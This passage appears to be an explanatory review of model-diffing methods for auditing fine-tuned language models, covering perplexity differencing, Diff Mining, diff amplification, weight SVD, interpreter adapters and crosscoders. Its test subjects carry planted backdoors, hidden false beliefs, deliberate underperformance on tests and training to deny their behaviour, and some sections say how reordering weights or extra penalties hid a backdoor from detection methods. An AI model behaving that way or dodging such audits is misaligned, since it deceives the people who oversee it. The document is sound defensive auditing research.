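In the two-answer example, the left side is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and the right side is −2, so the condition holds. If b were 1, the right side would be −1 and the condition would fail. The optimum would then give the preferred answer a probability of only 0.40, because the penalty for leaving the reference outweighs the reward. Yang and colleagues show that DPO's loss can keep falling while the model still favours the answer people rejected. For example, the loss falls when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.7.

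Their claim that the two methods then have different objectives needs a qualification. If raters disagree as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and the data include enough judgements of each pair, a sufficiently flexible model minimises DPO's loss exactly where b times the log-ratio gap equals the reward gap. Reward training has the same optimum, whether or not the condition holds. But if each pair has only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no finite optimum. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards drifted towards infinity. An auditor of a DPO model should therefore rely little on the size of an implicit reward, and should also check the final probabilities, since a log-ratio can favour an answer that the model still seldom gives.

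### Ranking what the model writes

The formula gives the implied reward of any answer the auditor thinks of. Finding the right answers to check is harder, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it concerns. *Perplexity differencing*, a method from 2026, takes candidate answers from the fine-tuned model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every word a probability of 0.1. A text with low perplexity under the fine-tuned model and high perplexity under the reference has a large log-ratio per word.

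The auditor takes about 10,000 openings from web pages, code or other general text. Each opening is three *tokens* (words or pieces of words) long. The fine-tuned model continues each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. It can write the continuation as plain text or as a reply to the message "Tell me anything." The auditor then computes each continuation's perplexity under both models, sorts the continuations by the difference and reads the top of the list.

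Tests of the method covered 76 model organisms with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included backdoors, false beliefs, insecure code and concealed exploitation of a reward model. For the vast majority of these models, the top 100 continuations included some that revealed the planted behaviour. Where a backdoor made the model repeat an exact sentence, that sentence usually ranked first, even though no opening contained the trigger. For models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, continuations near the top of the list included new kinds of harmful text, so the method does more than recover memorised sentences.

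These counts are somewhat inflated. For each model, the developers reported the best combination of source text and prompt format, which they could recognise because they knew what they were looking for. In a fairer test, an AI agent that did not know the answer received the lists from several combinations. On AuditBench, which has 14 hidden behaviours, the agent's mean detection rate was 0.73, and the lists improved detection more than any other tool on the benchmark had.

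The method worked nearly as often when the reference was an unrelated model from another family, OLMo 3 7B. Almost any other model assigns a low probability to a sentence about a planted false belief, so the reference mainly serves to filter out ordinary text. The method can therefore be used when a developer has not released the original model. An unrelated reference could also reveal a habit that the original model already had, which would be hidden if the original were the reference. But the auditor could not then attribute the habit to fine-tuning.

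Perplexity differencing failed on models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to do badly on tests deliberately. In one, it instead found a harmless habit, the overuse of double negatives, that the institute had added as a distraction. For a model that assumes its user is a woman, the top 100 continuations gave no clear sign of the assumption, and only a few in the top 200 hinted at it. The first failure makes sense because three random tokens seldom lead to an exam question, and a deliberately wrong answer may look like any other mistake. The second makes sense because an assumption about gender may change only a pronoun, which barely affects the average over 100 tokens.

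The developers also compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct with its base model. Many of the top continuations framed topics in terms of Chinese law, regulation or politics. Other Qwen models did not show the same pattern. Nobody had planted this behaviour for a test, so the result is some evidence that the method works outside model organisms. However, without a known answer, we can't count what the method missed.

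### Counting the words that fine-tuning favours

Fine-tuning can make a word more likely without the word ever appearing in the model's output. If the probability of "cat" rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, "cat" will still almost never be the most likely next word, so it will rarely appear in a list of continuations. *Diff Mining* looks for these shifts by running the reference and fine-tuned models over existing text and comparing their raw scores for every possible next token.

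The program usually takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it subtracts the reference's raw scores from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens that rose most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. One model organism had learned false facts about baking, such as the use of frozen butter. Its score for "cake" was higher than the reference's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size multiplies the odds of "cake" against a word with an unchanged score by about 19. The score for "Applied", which has little to do with baking, also rose in 20,179 contexts. The number of contexts in which a score rose means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ranking the tokens within each context avoids that problem.

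To deal with meaningless strings, the Diff Mining ranking relies on repetition and ignores how probable a token is, whereas Christian and colleagues weight by probability. The ranking assumes that accidental shifts vary from one context to the next. This keeps faint signals that weighting by probability would remove. For example, one model had learned to prefer cats although its training data contained only sequences of numbers, and "cats" was among the top 100 tokens in 11.7 per cent of contexts. In a test of perplexity differencing on a model of this kind, the continuations mentioned cats no more often than normal, apart from one revealing text at the top of one list. Some junk remains in the Diff Mining list too, including fragments of computer code.

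A single list mixes everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the parts, *Diff Mining* arranges the increases in a table with one row per context and one column per token, and approximates it as

table ≈ W × H,

where neither W nor H contains negative numbers. Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. The method is called *non-negative matrix factorisation*. On a model with false beliefs about both baking and comments in Python code, a version with five topics put baking words in English and Chinese in one topic and programming words in another. A third consisted of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The other two grouped lower-case word endings and words with the same pattern of spacing and capitals. So two of the five topics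 matched the planted subjects, and an auditor without the answer would have had to work out that the others were mostly by-products of how the documents were written.

The hardest test used a model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then trained further to hide them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52. "Chocolate" was among the top tokens in 12.5 per cent of contexts and matches the belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate. "Kotlin" matches a belief about code in the Kotlin programming language. "AI" appeared in about 60 per cent of contexts, which points to the theme all the beliefs share.

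An auditor can find a matching word without being able to infer the belief behind it. For example, "Kotlin" is not enough to suggest a belief that reward models penalise variables that may be empty. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "math" and "Tech", and with 52 beliefs on many subjects, a few words would match by chance. Applying the same matching to a model without the beliefs would show how many. The words found also depend on the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which fit a belief about answers in Spanish, while school mathematics problems produced "odds", which fits a belief about how to write probabilities.

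Diff Mining still worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as planted documents, although the signal was weaker. In many of these cases, the ordinary text also affected the model's output probabilities, including by making pornographic words more likely. The method's developers suggest that the original instruction training had suppressed these words and that the added web text partly reversed this. An auditor who saw the words on Diff Mining's list would be wrong to suspect a hidden objective, even though fine-tuning had favoured them.

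### Amplifying the difference

If a behaviour is too rare to see, an auditor can exaggerate the change that produced it. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, the auditor generates text from modified scores:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before).

At each step, the program computes both models' raw scores for the next token, combines them with this formula, picks a token and repeats. Suppose training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, a factor of 100. With α = 1, the formula applies that factor again, raising the probability to about one in 100.

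According to the KL formula, if training has reached its optimum, amplifying the probabilities of whole answers has the same effect as dividing b by 1 + α. In the two-answer example, α = 1 raises the second answer's probability from 0.65 to 0.93, exactly as training with b = 0.25 would. Because the program applies the amplification formula to one token at a time, it only approximates what the same reward would have produced under a weaker penalty.

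Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, reports these rates:

| Model | Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% bad medical advice in its training data | Harmful reply to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Model with a backdoor | Planted phrase, without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
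| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The OLMo trial tested whether amplification can give early warning. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, and had nothing to do with harmful requests. Before training, the model refused one request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. By the end of training, it complied about once in 100 attempts. After 5 per cent of the training, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts.

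This example is one request to one small model, chosen from a case in which the full run did produce the behaviour. To judge how far to trust the warning, a developer would also need to know how often amplification produces behaviour that has not appeared by the end of training. Setting α = 20 amplifies small random changes too. Some of the harmful samples were also muddled. In one, the model insulted the user and then added a note declining the request.

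Goodfire stresses that the amplified rate does not measure how common a behaviour is, because the method is designed to overstate it. The auditor has to look for the behaviour again in the unmodified model. A suitable α depends on the size of the difference between the models, which grows during training, so a value that gives readable text early in a run may produce nonsense later. *Diff Mining* does not require choosing α because it never generates text. With amplification, a word far down the list of candidates might need such a high α that the text would become incoherent before the word appeared.

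Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same formula to recover the content of the training data. They generate 50 texts with α = 1, starting from an empty string or a single word such as "The" or "It" so that the prompt suggests no subject. To avoid meaningless strings, at each step they exclude any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. A language model then summarises the texts, and another scores the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the planted facts. A score of 4 requires at least two specific details, such as names or numbers.

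The tests covered five sets of false facts in each of four models. The average score was at least 4 in 16 of the 20 cases. Amplification mattered much more for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Without it, that model averaged 1.82 across the five sets, while a model with 1 billion parameters still scored 3.71. In small models, the near-empty openings may therefore account for much of the score.

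The recovered texts also repeatedly mentioned a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one set and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated subjects, and every model learned to mention her during fine-tuning. She was not one of the planted facts, so the correction reflected unintended details of the dataset as well as intended ones. In four of the five sets, she appeared in between a quarter and just over half of the documents, and at a broadly similar rate in the recovered texts. In the baking set, however, she appeared in 0.5 per cent of the documents but 49 per cent of the recovered texts. How often something appears in amplified text is therefore an unreliable guide to how often it appeared in training.

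Developers have begun to use the method on released models. In its studies of what changed during training, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on logit diff amplification, another name for Goodfire's method.

### Finding what fine-tuning removed

Training can also teach a model to avoid a subject. The fine-tuned model will then seldom write about it, so its own continuations will not contain the evidence. An auditor can instead swap the two models' roles in perplexity differencing, using the reference to write the continuations and looking for those to which the reference assigns high probability and the fine-tuned model assigns low probability. The method's developers tried this on an AuditBench model with a planted secret loyalty. Several of the top-ranked texts mentioned the United States, which the fine-tuned model had become less likely to write about. *Diff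 Mining* can similarly look for words whose scores fell.

Amplification has a reverse gear too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) starts from the reference and moves away from the fine-tuned model:

log-probability = reference + α × (reference − fine-tuned),

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the reference, and a positive value goes past the reference in the opposite direction from training. Suppose the reference fails in one case in 100 and fine-tuning has cut this to one in 10,000. If a single choice decides between failure and success, α = 1 makes the failure happen about half the time. An auditor can then study what the failure looks like and search for prompts that still cause it in the fine-tuned model. The same α produces shifts of different sizes in different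 models, so the paper recommends the KL divergence from the reference as the common measure.

Most of what fine-tuning removes is removed deliberately. A chat assistant is less likely than its base model to ramble, insult people or explain how to make a weapon, so a reversed search will return plenty of such text. The search also cannot distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it has learned not to mention. The auditor could check by asking questions that require the fact without naming it and seeing whether the fine-tuned model still answers correctly.

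## What can be read from the change in weights?

An auditor who has the parameters of both models can compute the difference in weights without running either model, provided the two share an architecture. This difference includes the changes behind any hidden behaviour, even behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Comparing output probabilities can miss such behaviour, because it may not affect the outputs on the text the auditor chose.

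The individual numbers mean very little on their own. A language model keeps most of its parameters in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of internal signals into another. If one entry rises by 0.003, the effect depends on which signals reach that entry and on what later layers do with the result. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out that reordering a layer's hidden units, together with the weights that read from and write to them, makes the weight difference large but leaves every output the same. In their experiments, reordering alone hid a backdoor from methods that read weights.

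Separate fine-tunes of the same base model can also look alike. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how strongly a weight difference responds to each token, and finds a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes. A strong response to a token may therefore reflect the base model more than the fine-tuning. The paper's remedy is to compare each token's response with its responses in at least five clean fine-tunes.

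### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune in a restricted way that makes the difference easier to handle. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each original matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

new matrix = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold only 65,536. The trained pairs make up a *low-rank adapter*. At rank 1, A measures how well the incoming signals match a single pattern, and B lists the signals to add in proportion to the match. Rank 8 allows eight such patterns per matrix.

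The entries of B and A are no easier to interpret than those of W. Doubling B and halving A gives the same product, and *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) shows that infinitely many pairs produce any given update. The paper converts each product to a standard form (the singular value decomposition, explained below) and trains a network to predict facts about an adapter from that form alone. On unseen adapters, the network's predicted scores for a set of science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the real scores. For identifying which emotions the training texts expressed, its AUC was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The weights clearly carry information about behaviour, but some of it is much harder to extract.

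### Keeping the largest piece

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

difference = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is an input pattern, u is the output direction that the piece adds when the pattern is present, and σ, the *singular value*, is the strength of the piece. All the u and v have length one, the strongest piece comes first, and the input patterns are at right angles to one another. A two-by-two difference gives two pieces:

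| | Whole difference | Largest piece | Smaller piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Second row | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Singular value | | 5 | 1 |
| Adds for input (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Adds for input (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

*Truncation* keeps the larger piece of the weight change, discards the other, and adds the kept piece to the reference. Suppose the reference's matrix leaves its input unchanged. For the input (1, 1), the fine-tuned and truncated models both return (6, 6). For (1, −1), the fine-tuned model returns (2, −2), but the truncated model returns (1, −1), as the reference does, because truncation discarded the piece that changed the response to that input.

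*Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* had already reported that the largest pieces correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 study that also tests a decoding method based on amplified differences in raw scores, applies truncation to the 56 models of *AuditBench*. The developers of these models had used low-rank adapters to plant a behaviour and then to train the model not to admit it. The 2026 study looked closely at one adapter and found that, in most of its matrix differences, the largest piece held at least half of the squared size. The researchers guessed that the largest pieces carried the planted behaviour and the smaller ones the training to conceal it.

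They kept only the largest piece of each matrix difference, added the result to the reference, and asked the new model 15 general questions inviting it to describe its unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours. A trial succeeded if one of the ten matched the planted behaviour. For example, one model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it said that it sometimes hedged too much, but with the truncated adapter it described a tendency to agree too readily with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

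The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour, but only 18 to 38 per cent for models trained on transcripts that demonstrate it. The researchers offer two reasons for the gap. First, the documents put the behaviour into words, so a model trained on them can more easily describe it. Before the concealment training, these models admitted their behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the transcript models, and undoing the concealment cannot produce an admission that the model would not have made before that training. Second, the largest piece was less dominant in the transcript adapters, so behaviour and concealment may not fall into separate pieces.

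The first reason has better support, because *AuditBench* also found document-trained models easier to audit, using tools that don't involve singular values. The second rests on a comparison of two groups that also differ in how readily they describe themselves. The researchers say that the supposed split between behaviour and concealment is unverified. One test would be to add only the smaller pieces to the reference model. If the split is real, the resulting model should deny a behaviour it doesn't have. Fine-tuned models with no planted behaviour would also be a useful control, because GPT-5 had to propose ten behaviours whatever it read.

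Truncation did poorly on the model trained on 52 false beliefs about reward models, which had many planted habits. With one piece per matrix, the investigator identified none of the 52. With two or three pieces, it identified three out of a possible ten, and it began to suspect that reward models were involved only with three pieces.

### Does a concentrated change mean an understood one?

The truncation study concludes that fine-tuning's behavioural changes are "geometrically concentrated". If so, an auditor has fewer pieces of the weight change to examine, but still has to interpret them. The study puts the largest piece back into a model and examines the model's answers, but does not interpret the piece directly.

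A piece with a large singular value isn't necessarily important, either. In the two-by-two example, the input (11, −9) contains ten times as much of the pattern (1, −1) as of (1, 1). The larger piece adds (5, 5), while the smaller one adds (10, −10), which is twice as long. To know which piece matters, the auditor needs to know what inputs are typical, and the weight difference doesn't contain that information.

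Some of the concentration comes from LoRA, which limits the rank before training starts. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, examined three full fine-tunes, in which training could change every weight in the layers. In a typical layer, the 16 largest pieces of the change to one output matrix held only 15 to 19 per cent of the change's squared size.

Bulut's main experiment suggests that how concentrated a weight change is and how easily it can be read are only loosely connected. The planted backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to a different host. A script turned each weight difference into a one-page list of the tokens it affected most, and a language model read the list along with a brief describing the intended change. Among full fine-tunes, this reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged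 none of the 47 after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, so it had been relying on the right evidence. Among low-rank adapters, where the change has to be concentrated, it flagged none of 48 backdoored models. When the same reader was given the differences between the fine-tuned and reference models' outputs on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of those 48.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success with the largest pieces. They took the top four from each matrix that writes to the signals passed between layers, and scored each output direction against the whole vocabulary. Their best version first adjusts the direction for the average effect of the later layers. A word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 test settings. One backdoor made the model mention whales when the prompt contained a secret code, and "whale" ranked first. It still ranked first when training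 also penalised whale words on ordinary prompts, but the same penalty moved the whale words from first to below 8,000th in Diff Mining. Reading the weights can therefore reveal a behaviour that has almost vanished from the output probabilities.

The researchers had chosen the target words in advance, though, and a high-ranking word can mislead an auditor who has no such list. Another backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and words such as "illegal" ranked high in its weight difference. In the low-rank version, these words ranked just as high for a control model that had seen the same prompts and always refused. An auditor could therefore infer from them that training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch the refusals off. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) found a similar problem with adapters trained on a text game. Most of the game's command words ranked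 first somewhere in every adapter, so a word's first-place ranking did not distinguish one adapter from another.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, skip the word lists and train the changed model to describe the change in a sentence. In *Diff Interpretation Tuning* (DIT), they fine-tune one base model thousands of times, each time with a known label, such as a topic the model should keep mentioning. They then train one more low-rank adapter, the interpreter, on all the results. At each step they add a labelled difference and the interpreter to the base model, ask a fixed question, and adjust only the interpreter so that the correct label becomes more probable:

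loss = average over i of −log P(labelᵢ | question, base + differenceᵢ + interpreter).

Once trained, the same interpreter can go on top of any new fine-tune of that base model.

Goel and colleagues' first task used 4,760 rank-1 weight differences, each with its own hidden topic. One model, for example, brought up the NBA only when the message began with a secret code. A KL penalty kept its output close to the base model's on all other messages. They trained the interpreter on 4,660 of these differences and tested it on the other 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?"

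For the second task they made 8,860 rank-8 differences and again held back 100. They trained each on 100 news stories written from a single headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. No story contained the headline, and the interpreter had to supply it. A language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical):

| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
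|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guess from 20 answers | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| The same, with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Summarise a story the model writes | not applicable | not applicable | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |

On hidden topics, the interpreter without the code did about as well as the question-based method with the code. An AI agent that could question both the base and the changed model did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions. The interpreter's lead was smaller on headlines, because these models wrote about the right subject when asked for a news story.

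Goel and colleagues trained the topic interpreter only on rank-1 weight differences, but it scored 4.79 on rank-64 differences in Qwen3-4B and 4.88 in Gemma3-4B. On full fine-tunes, it scored 4.58 in Gemma but only 2.75 in Qwen. Asking the Qwen models 20 questions with the code scored 4.53, which shows that they had learned their topics and that the low score came from the interpreter. The interpreter also worked on a new kind of trigger, an invisible character in the message, scoring 4.66 when the character came at the start.

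The interpreters did not transfer between tasks. On Qwen, the topic interpreter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline interpreter scored 1.22 on topics, little better than asking the model directly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small variety of training examples. They also trained interpreters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and these got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. They tentatively suggest that finding a trigger is like finding the password that a program accepts, while finding the behaviour only requires seeing what the program does afterwards. The interpreters recovered the topic but not the code that triggers it, even though each weight difference had rank 1 in every matrix, the lowest rank a change can have.

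DIT may not read the weights directly. Its interpreter works inside the changed model while the model runs, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it responds to the weights or to the activations they produce. The interpreter could also disturb the change it is supposed to describe.

### When should an auditor believe the account?

An auditor can't tell from a good average score on labelled differences whether one particular account is true. The question "What topic were you trained on?" presupposes a topic, and every training example had one, so the interpreter was never trained to answer "none".

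Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a successor to DIT on eight kinds of planted behaviour, with an extra stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. It can describe behaviours far from its training examples, but they report a high rate of false positives. It tends to describe the behaviours used in training even in models that lack them, above all in the unmodified base model. When they applied it to two models that deliberately do badly on tests, 33.0 per cent of its answers described such behaviour, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other hidden behaviours. If one model in twenty did badly on purpose, one such answer would raise the probability that a given model was doing so from 5 to only about 10 per cent.

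The account also depends on the other models in the adapter's training set. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, the average rate of correct reports on one group of harmful models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent, although the audited weights were the same. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. Correct reports can also omit the main point. On the model with 52 beliefs about reward models, the adapter brought out 16 specific habits but never the aim of pleasing a reward model.

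Some of the invented quirks come from the base model. In a small test of the released adapters, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found that inserting a neutral phrase at the start of the answer led the base model to claim a quirk it didn't have, with or without the adapter. A misleading phrase made correct reports on changed models much less common.

A model trained to read weights can also learn to answer without using them. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to work out what small networks compute from their raw parameters. Its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent because it was taking a value from its input tokens and ignoring the matrices. A revised training procedure raised accuracy to 99.0 per cent. The developers could detect the shortcut because they knew the right answer for every network, but an auditor of a real fine-tune doesn't have those answers.

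Two projects reduce the dependence on planted behaviours. *LoRAcles* trains its readers on up to 100,000 adapters, each fine-tuned on a few ordinary documents, and uses questions about those documents as the labels. The readers have some success at naming triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning, but they still invent things and report only the most prominent changes. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face, most of them with no planted behaviour. Each model and its base received the same 1,523 safety prompts, and the measured change in harmful compliance served as the label. This teaches the adapter to report unintended side effects. But if a model misbehaves only on prompts outside that set, its label shows no change.

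Without a label, the interpreter's account is best treated as a lead to test on the model itself, with the interpreter removed. If the account describes excessive praise for a particular group, the auditor can ask questions with and without a mention of that group. This check does not work when the behavior depends on a secret trigger. If the account were "the NBA", an auditor who asked Goel and colleagues' model about other subjects would get normal answers whether the account was true or invented. The auditor could instead apply the interpreter to several clean fine-tunes and discount any topic it also reports for them. A word list computed from the weight difference would provide separate evidence, especially if basketball terms ranked high in that list but not in the lists for the clean fine-tunes.

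## What can be read from the change in activations?

An activation is the list of numbers that a model passes on at a chosen layer and token. The auditor runs both models on real text and subtracts the reference's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Because the text is real, the difference reflects the signals that normally reach the changed weights. The auditor needs to know those signals to judge which parts of the weight change matter.

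Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose one text gives (3, 1) in the reference and (4.2, 1.5) in the fine-tuned model, and another gives (−2, 4) and (−1.2, 3.5). The differences are (1.2, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.5), and their average is (1, 0). The first number rose on both texts, while the second rose on one and fell by the same amount on the other, so its average change is zero.

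Like the log-ratio, the difference covers only the texts the auditor ran, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in them.

### The Activation Difference Lens

For many model organisms, the average difference in activations is enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) take 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and average the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They call this method the *Activation Difference Lens*. Because the texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, what remains after averaging is a bias that the fine-tuned model has on any text.

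The lens translates the average into words in two ways. The *logit lens* treats the average as if it came from the model's last layer and computes which tokens would then be likely. *Patchscope*, which worked better, uses a prompt in which each line repeats a word after an arrow. The program replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with a multiple of the average difference, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the inserted signal. For a small Gemma model with false beliefs about baking, the top word was "Culinary", with a probability of 52 per cent. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, the top ten included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though with very low probabilities.

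The auditor can also *steer* the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations at every token while it writes. The program looks for the largest multiple that still produces coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered baking model began a scientific document about cake, and the cat model offered a "cozy cat coffee".

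The tests covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice. Another six played a game in which they concealed a secret word, and one loved cats. GPT-5 received the lens's words and steered answers and had to describe the fine-tuning. A rival agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead. A language model that knew the truth graded the descriptions from 1 to 5:

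| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false beliefs, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the general subject, while higher grades require identifying particular false facts. The lens usually showed that the training was about baking, but much less often that the model now recommends an oven temperature of 450 degrees. The agent without the lens did well on the secret-word models, which openly mention their game.

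### Mixing in ordinary text

The researchers suspect that the signal comes from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a bias towards baking at every token, including the first, helps the model predict the documents. Adding ordinary text to the training data should discourage this bias, because it makes ordinary text harder to predict.

To test this, they kept 40,000 planted documents and added different amounts of web text. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the signal substantially. With 40,000, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2. With 80,000, steered answers were hardly more similar to the planted documents than ordinary answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal had almost disappeared after the first 4,000, but the model also believed the false facts less. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can keep most of a planted belief while losing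 most of the signal.

Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training on a moderately narrow domain left a weaker trace than the model organisms' training did. The lens seems to depend on how uniform the training data are, so it would probably work less well on an ordinary commercial model than it did on the narrow model organisms.

Where the narrow signal exists, it is strong. In a test on ten organisms with false beliefs, the researchers subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The agent still identified the planted subject about as well as before.

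### Crosscoders

Averaging combines everything that changed into one direction at each token. A *crosscoder*, the method Lindsey and colleagues used to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, separates the activations into many features. It learns one dictionary for both models:

reference activation ≈ f₁(x)a₁ + f₂(x)a₂ + …

fine-tuned activation ≈ f₁(x)b₁ + f₂(x)b₂ + …

Here fⱼ(x) is how strongly feature j is active on text x. It is never negative, it is zero for most features on any given text, and it is the same for both models. The vectors aⱼ and bⱼ are the feature's directions in the reference and the fine-tuned model. (Each sum also includes a constant.) The original version minimises

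squared error in the reference + squared error in the fine-tuned model + λ × sum of fⱼ(x)(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖),

where ‖aⱼ‖ is the length of aⱼ. The last term, an *L1 penalty*, keeps most features inactive. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, aⱼ should shrink to zero, because it does nothing to improve the reconstruction of the reference. The score for each feature is

½ × (1 + (‖bⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖)/max(‖aⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)).

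A feature with the same length in both models scores 0.5. One with length 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the reference scores 0.95. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as belonging only to the fine-tuned model, and those below 0.1 as belonging only to the reference.

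### Why shared features can look new

The L1 penalty can produce a score near 1 for a concept that both models use. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount u of it. That model's loss is (c − u)² + λu, which is lowest at u = c − λ/2, or at u = 0 if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept with c = 2 in the fine-tuned model and c = 0.4 in the reference is reconstructed as 1.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The feature then scores 1, as if fine-tuning had introduced it, although the reference contains the concept at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

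The other fault is *latent decoupling*. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1. The crosscoder can use one shared feature, with a penalty of λ × (1 + 1), or a separate feature for each model, with penalties of λ × 1 and λ × 1. The totals are equal, so training does not favor the shared feature, and an auditor may mistake a duplicate for a new concept.

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and calculate what multiple of it best fits the reference's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. In practice, they compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed, which reveals decoupling, and for the part it failed to reconstruct,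 which reveals shrinkage.

They applied this check, *Latent Scaling*, to crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model, and most failed the check. The remedy, *BatchTopK*, replaces the penalty on length with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, here about 100 per token on average. A small vector in the reference is then not penalized, while splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited activations. Fewer features looked chat-specific with this version, but nearly all of them passed.

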